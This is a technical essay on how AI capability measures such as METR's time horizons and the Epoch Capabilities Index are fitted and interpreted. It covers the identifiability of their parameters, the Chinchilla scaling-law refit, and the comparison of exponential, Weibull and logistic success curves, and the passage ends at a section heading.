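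Epoch AI's *FAQ* nevertheless calls the scale linear. It says that, in theory, a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, though other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. The assumed S-curve makes the two jumps equal, and nobody has measured impressiveness separately to check whether they are.

### One picture on two axes

The choice of axis affects how people read two well-known charts of AI progress. The best AI systems' scores rise in a nearly straight line on the ECI chart, while METR's time horizons grow exponentially. Some critics argue that both charts show the same trend on different vertical axes.

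The formulas support them. In the standard curve, ln h occupies the place of ability and ln t the place of difficulty. The logarithm of the horizon is therefore an ability of the same kind as the ECI, and the horizon itself is that ability after exponentiation. Ho and colleagues also found the connection in data. They fitted a line relating capability C to the logarithm of the horizon and obtained an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. With the horizon in minutes, the line corresponds to

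horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives a horizon of about three hours. The capability of the best systems rose by about 0.55 units a year. If that rate holds, the horizon is multiplied by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, every year.

This agreement was informative because the 38 benchmarks in the original fit did not include METR's. Newer comparisons are less informative. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the 59 benchmarks that now determine the index, so some agreement between the two measures is automatic.

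The critics also argue that hours are a poor scale for capability. METR's estimate was just under 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in hours, the step between them is larger than all progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Even allowing for the wide uncertainty in both estimates, few people would say that one product update improved capability that much.

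They also offer an explanation for the exponential growth in horizons. The time people need for a task may grow exponentially with its difficulty, with a less skilled person needing some constant multiple of a more skilled person's time. Psychologists' models of response times often have this form, and Xu and colleagues use a similar one for the length of reasoning. If it holds for METR's tasks, steady progress in ability would make horizons grow exponentially because of how human task times increase with difficulty.

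Defenders of the time horizon can reply that human time gives the axis a meaning that an abstract ability score lacks. Nguyen and Fithian call this capability anchoring. An analyst estimates abilities and difficulties jointly, relates difficulty to an outside measure such as human time, and then expresses each system's ability as the value of that measure at which the system has a 50% chance of success. The Lexile Framework, which measures reading ability, is an earlier example.

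Anchoring solves part of the problem. Transforming the ability axis by any increasing function, and reshaping the success curve to match, leaves each system's success rate at each human time unchanged. The human time at which that rate crosses 50% is therefore unchanged too, so horizons don't have the ambiguity that affects θ and the ECI.

But even if each system's value is meaningful, equal steps between values need not be equal steps in capability. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This conclusion relies on their own difficulty scale, but relabelling ability can't change the pattern behind it, which is that AI systems succeed at nearly the same rate on 15-minute tasks as on 4-minute tasks. Much longer tasks also may not follow the roughly linear relationship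 found elsewhere in the range.

Anchoring also depends on the outside measure having the same meaning across the whole range, which Nguyen and Fithian assume without testing. If the people who attempted the long tasks had less relevant expertise than those who attempted the short ones, the recorded times for the long tasks would be too long, and the choice of people would distort the axis despite the anchoring.

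The reply therefore holds for the claim that METR's time horizon has grown exponentially, but not for the claim that capability has. An evaluator can avoid the issue by reporting how the AI systems rank, or the date when one first passed half its runs on eight-hour tasks, because neither depends on the choice of axis.

### What correlated scores can show

AI systems that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Psychologists find the same pattern in human test scores and often explain it with a general factor, a single ability that contributes to performance on every test. At least two other explanations can account for the same correlations.

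If three tests all have a correlation of 0.36 with each other, a general factor could explain this. Each test would have a correlation of 0.6 with a single ability, since 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Overlapping skills would also produce the same correlations. Suppose each test draws on 25 independent skills of equal weight. Tests 1 and 2 share nine of them, tests 1 and 3 share a different nine, tests 2 and 3 share nine more, and each test has seven of its own. The correlation between any two tests is 9/25, again 0.36, though no skill contributes to all three.

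The skills could also reinforce each other. Suppose each test measures one skill, and the level of that skill is an independent part plus 15% of the combined levels of the other two. The correlations are again 0.36, with no general ability and no skill that two tests share. In 2006, the psychologist Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed this kind of explanation for human intelligence, called mutualism.

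If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, their means, variances and correlations fully determine that distribution, so even unlimited scores of this kind could not distinguish the three explanations. The share of variance explained would not help either. Principal component analysis finds the combination of tests that captures the most variation, and this first component would explain 57% of the variation in all three cases.

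The equivalence can also hold for individual passes and failures. Suppose half of all AI systems are strong and have an 80% chance of passing each of three tasks, while the rest are weak and have a 20% chance. Then 26% of systems pass all three tasks, 26% fail all three, and each of the six mixed patterns has a probability of 8%. A model with no ability, only links between tasks, can produce the same probabilities. Suppose each pair of tasks with matching outcomes makes a pattern about 1.8 times as likely. All-pass and all-fail patterns each have three matching pairs, while a mixed pattern has one, so each of those two is about 3.25 times as likely as any mixed pattern, which again gives 26% and 8%. In 2018 Maarten Marsman and colleagues showed that such exact matches exist between a broad class of network models and item response models.

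A study can show that one number per AI system summarises benchmark scores well, but not that a single ability produces those scores. Ho and colleagues make the first claim, using 1,324 scores from 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks. Predictions from one capability number had an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. They call the single number a simplification, and the prediction errors have a pattern. Claude systems did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images and on which Google's Gemini systems did better than predicted.

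Ho and colleagues summarise Greg Burnham's principal component analysis of nearly the same data, which found that two components explain most of the variance. One corresponds roughly to the ECI, and the other to what he calls "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths. This is the level-and-lean description from the rotation example. The analysis produces those axes because its first component is defined to capture as much variation as possible, but rotated axes would fit the scores equally well.

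Other work finds less support for a single ability shared across benchmarks. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language systems on six benchmarks. Estimating a separate ability for each benchmark gave better results than estimating a single ability across all six or using models with several abilities. They wanted to evaluate systems efficiently during training, so this is evidence about which summary is useful for that purpose, not a direct test for a general factor.

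The result also depends on who takes the tests. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions, while many AI systems show the reverse. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* adds abilities mainly because a single scale can't rank people above these systems on one test and below them on the other. AI systems may line up along one dimension partly because they are so similar.

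Shared training data and computing power could account for that similarity. If three skills each had a correlation of 0.6 with the logarithm of training compute and had nothing else in common, their scores would again have correlations of 0.36 with each other. This possibility is realistic, since Ho and colleagues' capability estimates rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a few components explained much of the variation in benchmark scores and rose with compute in the same way within families of AI systems.

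None of these analyses rules out compute. The ECI uses only benchmark scores, and both Hofmann and colleagues and Luo and colleagues fit their models only to right and wrong answers. Shared data is even harder to rule out, because public leaderboards contain many variants of the same system. Luo and colleagues' comparison, for example, includes OpenBuddy and Smaug, which are both versions of Llama-3-70B.

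The explanations do differ on what would happen if a developer trained a system hard on coding alone. If compute normally raises many separate skills together, coding could improve while vision and maths stayed the same, but if one ability limits every score, vision and maths should improve too. The Claude systems' profile fits the separate-skills explanation somewhat better, although Ho and colleagues regard it as only weak evidence that developers focus on different areas.

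## Checking what the data at hand determine

Unlimited data from runs at three task lengths would determine both parameters of the standard curve. An evaluator with only 60 runs also needs to know how precisely those runs determine them, which the best-fitting values alone don't show. A fitting program returns h = 60 minutes and a slope of b = 1 whether the results rule out b = 0.5 or give only weak evidence against it. Four checks can help her judge the precision.

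### Profile likelihood

Raue, Kreutz and colleagues (2009), in *Structural and practical identifiability analysis of partially observed dynamical models*, proposed using the profile likelihood to test whether models of reactions inside cells are identifiable. The evaluator fixes one parameter at a range of values, refits all the others each time, and plots how far the log-likelihood falls below its maximum.

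Refitting the other parameters can change how plausible a value looks. In the running example, moving h to two hours while holding b at 1 cuts the likelihood to a fifteenth. Refitting b lowers it to 0.72, and the likelihood then drops only to about an eighth, so a two-hour horizon is less implausible than it looks with b fixed.

The next table gives the profile of the slope. The example's results are symmetrical around one hour, so the best h is 60 minutes for every slope.

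| Slope b held at | Loss of log-likelihood after refitting h | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.15 | 14 seconds |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 3.8 minutes |
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 9.4 minutes |
| 1 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 4.59 | 30 minutes |

The usual 95% range contains every value with a loss below 1.92, or a likelihood at least about a seventh of the maximum. The cutoff is 1.92 because twice the loss approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which has 95% of its probability below 3.84. The slope's range is 0.48 to 1.61. The 80% horizon goes from 3.3 to 25 minutes over that range, and the 99% horizon goes from a quarter of a second to 3.5 minutes.

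These two horizon ranges are slightly too narrow because they pair each slope only with its best h. *Implementing measurement error models with mechanistic mathematical models in a likelihood-based framework* notes that the profile method works for any combination of parameters, so the evaluator can profile the horizon itself. This gives 2.7 to 31 minutes for the 80% horizon and 0.2 seconds to 3.7 minutes for the 99% horizon. The 50% horizon lies between 31 and 115 minutes. The 60 runs therefore determine the 50% horizon to within a factor of four but leave a thousandfold range for the 99% horizon, even if the logistic formula is exactly right.

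A completely flat profile means the parameter is structurally non-identifiable. The slope's profile would be completely flat if the evaluator had used only 15-minute tasks.

Practical non-identifiability is less obvious because the profile has a lowest point, but it levels off on one or both sides before reaching the cutoff. Suppose a stronger system passes 20 of 20 runs at 15 minutes, 19 at one hour and 18 at four hours. Its best-fitting 50% horizon is 37 hours. The loss reaches the cutoff of 1.92 at about six hours, but never exceeds 1.16 for horizons longer than 37 hours. As the horizon grows without limit, the fitted curve approaches 95% success at every length, which three failures in 60 runs can't exclude. The range for h therefore starts at about six hours and has no upper end.

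The cutoff is partly a convention because, as *Practical unidentifiability of a simple vector-borne disease model* points out, shallowness is a matter of degree and analysts choose where to draw the line. The 1.92 figure also assumes independent runs. Results within METR's task families are correlated, so a plain profile of METR's data would be too narrow. METR instead uses a bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within them, then attempts, and refits the curve each time. The spread of the refitted values gives the confidence intervals.

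### The information matrix

A faster check uses only the shape of the log-likelihood near its maximum. The information matrix contains the negative second derivatives of the log-likelihood and measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values. Its inverse gives approximate variances for the estimates and the correlations between them. If the matrix has no inverse, some combination of parameters can change at least slightly without affecting the fit. A correlation close to 1 or −1 means that a change in one parameter can largely offset a change in another.

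In the running example, the correlation between the slope and the logarithm of h is zero, because the runs are balanced around the 50% point. For the stronger system it is −0.96. Nearly all its results lie on the upper part of the curve, so a shallower slope with a longer horizon fits them almost as well as a steeper slope with a shorter one.

The matrix describes curvature at a single point, so it can be misleading when the log-likelihood is lopsided. The ranges below are all for the original 60 runs.

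| Quantity | Best estimate | 95% range from the profile | 95% range from the information matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 1 | 0.48 to 1.61 | 0.44 to 1.56 |
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 31 to 115 minutes | 34 to 107 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 2.7 to 31 minutes | 5.7 to 39 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 0.2 seconds to 3.7 minutes | 2.6 seconds to 8.4 minutes |

The two methods agree well on the slope and the 50% horizon, less well on the 80% horizon and badly on the 99% horizon. For the stronger system, the matrix gives a 50% horizon between half an hour and 2,800 hours. The lower end is absurd for a system that passed 19 of 20 one-hour runs, and the upper end wrongly suggests that the results set an upper limit.

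Raue and colleagues found the same fault in real data. In their model of a signalling pathway, the profile put a lower limit but no upper limit on the rate at which a protein complex enters the cell nucleus, but the curvature method gave an upper limit. It always gives one for a structurally identifiable parameter, so it can't detect practical non-identifiability as they define it.

### Refitting to simulated data

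The third check tests the whole procedure, including the software. The evaluator chooses parameter values, simulates results from the model with the same number of runs and task lengths as the real test, and fits the model to them. After many repetitions, she compares the estimates with the values she chose. If the estimates vary widely, the test is too small for the purpose. If they are consistently too high or too low, the method is biased. If they stay near the fitting program's starting values whatever the true values are, the software is at fault.

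Suppose the true curve has h = 60 minutes and b = 1. One set of 60 simulated runs might contain 14, 10 and 6 passes at the three lengths, which gives a slope of 0.61 and an 80% horizon of six minutes. Another might contain 18, 10 and 2, which gives a slope of 1.58 and a horizon of 25 minutes. Neither result would be rare. On average, 8 of the 40 runs at the two outer lengths should be failures at 15 minutes or passes at four hours. The first set has 12 such runs, and 12 or more occur in 9% of simulations. The second has 4, and 4 or fewer occur in 8%.

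Simulated results come from the model itself, so recovering the right parameters from them doesn't show that the model suits real tasks. Simulation can also be used to study a specific flaw in the data, as Barry did for errors in the human task times in METR's March 2026 note. He made 200 copies of the data at each of several levels of added noise, refitted the curve to every copy, and extrapolated the trend back to zero noise. This reduced the estimated 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.

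When Barry added about as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, 95% of the refits gave a horizon between 0% and 150% longer. He warns readers not to rely on the corrected number. The check does show that errors in human times tend to lengthen the 50% horizon of a system near the top of the task range, though the size of the effect is very uncertain.

### Comparing prior and posterior

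In a Bayesian fit, the prior distribution describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the results, and the posterior describes what is plausible afterwards. If the two are nearly the same for some quantity, the results added almost no information about it, and the posterior mostly reflects the analyst's assumption.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss's reanalysis, mentions a growth curve on which ability becomes infinite at a finite date, called a finite-time singularity. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. Moss wasn't surprised and concluded that the data are uninformative about the date. A forecaster could still have published the date with a credible interval, which would have looked like a finding even though it mostly reflected the prior. The result isn't evidence against a singularity either, since the posterior would have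 stayed close to the prior whether or not there was going to be one.

The check is less reliable in the other direction, because a posterior can move even when the data can't identify the quantity. In the one-parameter model from item response theory, for example, results depend only on ability minus difficulty. If both have a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and unlimited data show that the difference is exactly 2, the posterior for ability has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.71. It has moved and narrowed, although no amount of data could separate ability from difficulty. Widening the prior for difficulty to a standard deviation of 3 lowers the posterior mean for ability to 0.2.

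Refitting with different priors exposes this problem. Moss did no sensitivity analysis of this kind, explaining that he wouldn't expect the priors to matter much with so much data. That is reasonable for quantities that many runs inform directly, but not for the singularity date, whose posterior was the same as its prior.

### How short tasks change METR's long horizons

METR's earlier fits penalized the slope b by subtracting a multiple of b² from the log-likelihood. This has the same effect as a normal prior centred on a slope of zero, where success wouldn't depend on task length. The penalty made every fitted curve a little too shallow. It raised the 50% horizons of strong systems and usually lowered those of weak ones, as METR explains. It also generally lowered 80% horizons.

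The results constrain a curve most tightly at the task lengths where they are most informative, so changing the slope roughly rotates the curve around a point there. In a simple hypothetical example, a strong system passes two thirds of four-hour tasks and a weak one passes a third of four-minute tasks, and both success rates are held fixed while the slope changes.

| | Slope 1 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
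| Strong system, 50% horizon | 8 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Strong system, 80% horizon | 2 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Weak system, 50% horizon | 2 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
| Weak system, 80% horizon | 30 seconds | 18 seconds |

For a strong system, the 50% point lies beyond the well-measured part of the curve, so a shallower curve puts that point at a longer task length. Results on much longer tasks would constrain the slope, but METR's suite has no tasks over 30 hours, so a system with a horizon of half a day has few results beyond its 50% point. METR's correction kept the penalty term in the code but cut its weight to a ten-thousandth of the former value, which makes it negligible.

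Barry demonstrated the same weakness by editing the results of Claude Opus 4.6. He changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitted the curve. Although the edited results were strictly better, the system's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Under the standard curve's formula, these figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to between 0.9 and 1.

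The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail them. If a system fails 2 of 20 runs, the log-likelihood is 7.3 lower with a predicted success rate of 99.9% than with one of 90%. In the running example, a drop of 1.92 is enough to exclude a slope. The fit therefore flattens the curve to give these failures a higher probability, and the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. If the failures are removed, the fitted curve can be steep again.

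Opus 4.6's estimated horizon, which exceeds eight hours by at least half a working day, depends partly on a few failures at tasks that take people minutes. Barry found a substantial drop in the 50% horizon only for this system, whose horizon was closest to the suite's longest task lengths. Giving all systems a common slope would remove much of this sensitivity, and such a model also did best in METR's tests on left-out task families. Adding longer tasks would address the cause. When METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, the upper confidence limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, according to METR's January announcement.

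### The Chinchilla scaling law

Researchers who study AI training had already met these problems in an influential fit. A scaling law predicts how well a language system will predict text from the size of its network and the amount of text used in training. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 systems and fitted the formula

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights in the network, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The other five symbols are parameters to be estimated. The formula is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after a system the team trained using its results. It implies that the best network size for a given amount of computing power is proportional to that amount raised to the power a = β/(α + β). If a is one half, size and data should grow at the same rate.

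The team reported an interval for a from 0.454 to 0.455. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of points in a published figure and refitted the formula. They estimated a at 0.51. Their 80% interval was about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the width of the original. Intervals shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 runs.

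The problem arose because the optimizer, the routine that searches for the best parameters, stopped too early. Hoffmann's team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, and the smaller values triggered the early stop. The same thing happened in the bootstrap refits, so the estimates barely moved from their starting values and the intervals came out very narrow. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this explanation. Refitting to data simulated from several sets of known parameters would probably have revealed the fault.

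Because of the error, the published parameters implied about 70 training tokens per weight, although the team's other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The corrected fit also gives about 20, but for training runs of 10^26 operations or more, it is compatible with any ratio from 4 to 40.

Besiroglu and colleagues' estimates also show that a target can be well determined when the parameters behind it are not. They estimated B at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293. When they included five outlying runs, B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, but a stayed at 0.51. Because B and β compensate for each other, rounding one without refitting the other is also risky. The original paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which by itself raises the predicted contribution of limited data by about 13% for a typical training set.

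A later extraction of data from the original paper's graphics supports the correction. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) obtained an interval for *a* that is about 0.045 wide and centred near 0.50. The advice to scale size and data together therefore still holds, but with less precision than originally claimed.

### Later work on scaling-law fits

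Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original Chinchilla paper was ambiguous about network sizes, with differences of up to 15.2% between possible readings. The choice of reading hardly affected the fitted law or the ratio of 20 tokens per weight. They then deliberately distorted the sizes. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed A but barely changed the exponents, since A can compensate for the factor exactly. Adding a constant to every size was more harmful. Over the range they tried, α went from 0.20 to 0.48, and the best ratio of tokens to weights changed as computing power grew.

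Other work examines which training runs make it possible to identify the law. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, applied an information-matrix check to experiments that train every system with the same number of tokens per weight. If that number is 20 and both exponents are 0.3, the results depend on A and B only through A + 0.41B, so A = 400 with B = 400 fits as well as A = 200 with B = 891. But at 200 tokens per weight, the second pair predicts a reducible error (the part above E) about 21% lower than the first.

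Real exponents are rarely identical, so the problem is practical instead of structural. Kricheli and colleagues measure its severity by the condition number, which compares how well the data determine the best-determined and worst-determined combinations of parameters, as a ratio. For A and B, it grows as the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. Of 24 published experimental designs, 13 missed the paper's target. Hoffmann's met it because it covered a wide range of ratios. Most of the failures were within a factor of four of the target, which the paper describes as weak separation of size from data, not a useless fit. In the paper's own experiments, designs with more varied ratios predicted held-out results better in 97.3% of comparisons, though the networks had only 5 to 77 million weights.

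Even with a good optimizer, the data may not determine the forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched four real data sets for laws that fit at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. They extrapolated these laws to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data. The computing power needed to reach a given error differed between laws by a factor of 14 in one data set and 146 in another. Part of that spread comes from poor optimization, because the misfit of the standard fits was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible.

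Mlodozeniec and Frei developed a search to separate the two causes. It divides the parameter space into boxes and calculates the smallest misfit possible in each, then discards boxes that can't contain a good enough fit and subdivides the rest. They used it on an invented data set to prove that two laws were both within 1% of the best possible fit, even though the laws differed 75-fold in the computing power needed to reach the same error.

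The 1% tolerance isn't a confidence level, and the method doesn't account for random variation between training runs. With a few dozen runs, though, a 1% difference in misfit would normally be far too small to exclude either law. For the four real data sets, proving limits at such tight tolerances took too much computation, so the ranges come from an ordinary search for extreme fits, and the true ranges may be wider.

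## Fitting rival curves of success against task length

An evaluator who fits only the standard curve can learn how well the results determine its parameters, but not how much her answer depends on the choice of formula. To find that out, she has to fit other formulas to the same results and compare the values they give for her target quantity.

An analyst can't try every formula, and close copies of the standard curve would add little. A good set of candidates starts with the simplest proposed mechanism as a baseline. An extension with one more parameter tests the baseline's main assumption. A two-parameter formula from another field shows whether the extension fits because its mechanism is right or only because it has two parameters. A curve with no fixed formula shows how much of an answer comes from the results rather than from the choice of formula.

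For success against human time, these are usually the exponential curve, the Weibull curve, the logistic curve and isotonic regression.

### Three formulas and their horizons

The exponential and Weibull curves come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long patients live or machines last. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, which here means the chance of failing in the next minute of task length (measured in human time), given no failure so far.

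If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of success declines exponentially with task length. The 50% horizon h is then a half-life, because every additional h minutes of task length halves the chance of success.

The Weibull curve adds a shape parameter k and reduces to the exponential curve when k = 1. Each doubling of task length multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(k − 1), so the rate falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. With k = 0.6, it falls by about a quarter per doubling.

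The logistic curve comes from the statistics of testing, where the horizontal axis is difficulty and nothing has to happen over time.

| Curve | Success at human time t | Human time at which success is p | 99% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2^(−t/h) | h × log2(1/p) | 1/69 |
| Weibull | 2^(−(t/h)^k) | h × (log2(1/p))^(1/k) | 1/1,160 if k = 0.6 |
| Logistic | 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b) | h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b) | 1/99 if b = 1 |

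In each formula, h is the 50% horizon. The exponential curve has no other parameter, so its 80% horizon is always 0.322 times its 50% horizon. The other two curves can match any ratio between those horizons, which makes them harder to refute.

### The sixty runs under each formula

The running example has 16 passes in 20 runs on 15-minute tasks, 10 in 20 on 1-hour tasks and 4 in 20 on 4-hour tasks. The table compares the exact logistic fit with the best exponential curve and with a Weibull curve with shape 0.6.

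| | Logistic, h = 60 minutes, b = 1 | Weibull, h = 60 minutes, k = 0.6 | Exponential, h = 78 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of log-likelihood | 0 | 0.2 | 1.3 |
| Success at 15 minutes | 80% | 74% | 88% |
| Success at 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| Success at 4 hours | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Success at 24 hours | 4% | 0.9% | 0.0003% |
| 80% horizon | 15 minutes | 9 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 36 seconds | 3 seconds | 68 seconds |

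None of the losses reaches 1.92, the usual cutoff for excluding a parameter value. The 50% horizons are within a third of each other, but the 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 20, and the chances of success on a day-long task differ by a factor of more than 10,000.

The best Weibull fit has a shape of about 0.69 rather than 0.6, a loss of only 0.06, and a 99% horizon of about 9 seconds. The exponential curve's likelihood is 1.24 log units lower than that of the best Weibull fit, so the 60 runs don't exclude a constant hazard rate.

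The exponential curve is simpler than the logistic curve but fits less well, and two standard scoring rules rank them differently. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) subtracts one unit of log-likelihood for each parameter, which leaves the logistic curve ahead by 0.3. For each parameter, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) subtracts half the logarithm of the number of runs, about 2 units here, which puts the exponential curve ahead by 0.75.

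More runs at the same three lengths would eventually help, because neither survival curve can pass through all three rates. If the rates stayed the same, about 93 runs would put the constant hazard rate outside the Weibull fit's 95% range, and about 2,000 would make the best Weibull curve fit 1.92 units worse than the logistic one.

### Ord's half-life

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the exponential curve to explain METR's results. A long task may consist of many steps, and failing any one may mean failing the task. If every minute's worth of steps carries the same independent risk of failure, the success rate declines exponentially with task length.

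The proposal also explains why a system that can do one day's work can't just do it twice to complete a two-day task. A system with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord drew exponential curves over METR's published success rates for six AI systems. The exponential curves fitted better than the logistic curves for some systems and worse for others, and he judged the overall fit about equal. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one free parameter instead of two, which made it more likely before anyone looked at the data. He called the evidence suggestive and asked for a formal comparison.

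Ord also checked the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to 0.322, given the noise.

That is reasonable for one system. But Kwa and colleagues found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons, and the exponential curve predicts a factor of only 3.1. If noise alone caused the difference, some systems should have had factors below 3.1, although the systems share the same tasks, so their errors may be in the same direction. A Weibull curve gives factors of four to six when its shape parameter is between about 0.63 and 0.82.

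Ord pointed out that human results fitted the proposal less well. The people METR timed succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks. With a constant hazard rate, their success rate would fall to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined people of different abilities.

### Hamilton's Weibull fits and Ord's change of mind

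In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull and logistic curves to METR's results. The Weibull shape parameter was below 1 for every AI system and about 0.37 for humans. A Weibull curve with the human shape and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours predicts 22% success at 12 hours, which agrees with the human results Ord had found puzzling.

Hamilton compared the two formulas using BIC. Both have two parameters, so BIC ranks them by fit alone. The Weibull and logistic curves each did better for seven AI systems, and the logistic did slightly better in a joint fit to all the systems.

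On 4 February, Ord abandoned the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He was persuaded because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every AI system. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because the Weibull formula includes the exponential and so can never fit worse. However, Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Weibull fits can't distinguish a hazard rate that falls during a task from a mix of easy and hard tasks. Ord had raised the possibility of such a mix in a footnote in 2025.

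Ord slightly favoured the Weibull curve over the logistic because he found it more plausible in advance, although the logistic fitted slightly better. His 2025 preference for the exponential also rested partly on plausibility, which other analysts may judge differently. He added that the data do not show which formula is right, so 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

The choice of formula affects the expected wait for reliable systems. If all horizons double every seven months, a half-life curve implies that the 99% horizon reaches a given task length about 3.6 years after the 50% horizon does. The delay is about 3.9 years with a logistic curve with a slope of 1, and about 5.9 years with a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6.

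Hamilton describes the shape parameters he fitted for the strongest AI systems as ranging from 0.6 to 0.9, and Zhao reports the same range, but Ord says they cluster around 0.6. A change in the data may explain the difference. Hamilton published his first fits six days before METR released its larger task suite, and he reran them on the new data the day before Ord wrote.

Zhao's logistic fits make this explanation plausible. GPT-5's slope was 1.11 on the original suite and 0.79 on the larger one. Weibull curves with the same ratios between their 80% and 50% horizons would have shapes of about 0.91 and 0.65. The equivalent shape also fell for the other three strong systems that Zhao fitted to both versions, though only slightly for one. However, Hamilton reported that the rerun made no real difference to his findings.

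The other discrepancy is in the tail, where Hamilton writes in a single sentence that the Weibull curve's 99.9% horizon is 10 times shorter than the logistic curve's and that it is 100 times shorter. The smaller figure was probably meant for 99%, because the gap widens as the required success rate rises. In the running example, with a shape of 0.6, the factor is about 12 at 99% and 54 at 99.9%. With the best-fitting shape, the factors are only 4 and 12. Ord gives a factor of 20 at 99%, so the size of the disagreement between the two formulas depends on details of the fit.

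Ord was also puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5. It had a long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so he expected a low, more human-like shape. But its estimated shape was similar to that of other AI systems. He suspected noise, since there is little data on any one system.

### Good exponential fits elsewhere

Exponential curves also fit some results from outside METR's suite. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) studied AI attempts at 50 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing programs. They sorted the problems into six groups by human time and fitted an exponential curve to the group averages for each of 22 AI configurations, with a median R² of 0.92.

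The half-lives were close to the 50% horizons from logistic fits. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the half-life was 4.07 hours and the horizon was 4.28 hours. But the half-life was sensitive to the grouping, rising from 3.76 hours with five groups to 5.01 with eight. The method uses the logarithm of the success rate, so Holmes and Schmitt had to drop groups with no successes. Dropping them probably makes the decline look slower, since they are the groups where a system did worst.

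They doubt that this good fit confirms the mechanism. Solving a Project Euler problem usually depends on finding one mathematical shortcut, after which there is little work left to get wrong. The exponential curve can therefore fit well even when a long chain of equally risky steps describes the work poorly.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) provides a clearer warning because its experiment recorded individual steps. Mittal tested nine AI systems on four kinds of artificial task with a known number of steps, then used AIC to compare a geometric curve (the exponential curve for whole steps) with a straight line and a threshold curve. The geometric curve scored best in 28 of the 36 combinations of system and task.

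But accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, so the hazard rate was rising. The geometric curve could still win because neither rival had a separate parameter for how quickly the hazard changes, as a Weibull curve does.

On the tool-use task, for example, DeepSeek-V3 passed 67% of tasks with eight steps and 27% of those with sixteen. A constant hazard rate fitted to the eight-step result predicts 45% at sixteen steps, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 1.7 matches both results. Judging from the reported rates, there were only about 15 runs at each length, so chance could account for much of the gap between 45% and 27%.

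*Beyond pass@1* (2026) compares success on longer tasks with a constant-hazard prediction and concludes that success declines faster than predicted. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33% on tasks four times as long, but it passed only 22%. The average for all ten AI systems tested declined more slowly than predicted, from 76% to 51% rather than to 34%. Averaging over unequal systems slows the apparent decline, so the overall figures also don't establish whether success declines faster than a constant hazard predicts.

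### Barry's curves for Claude Opus 4.6

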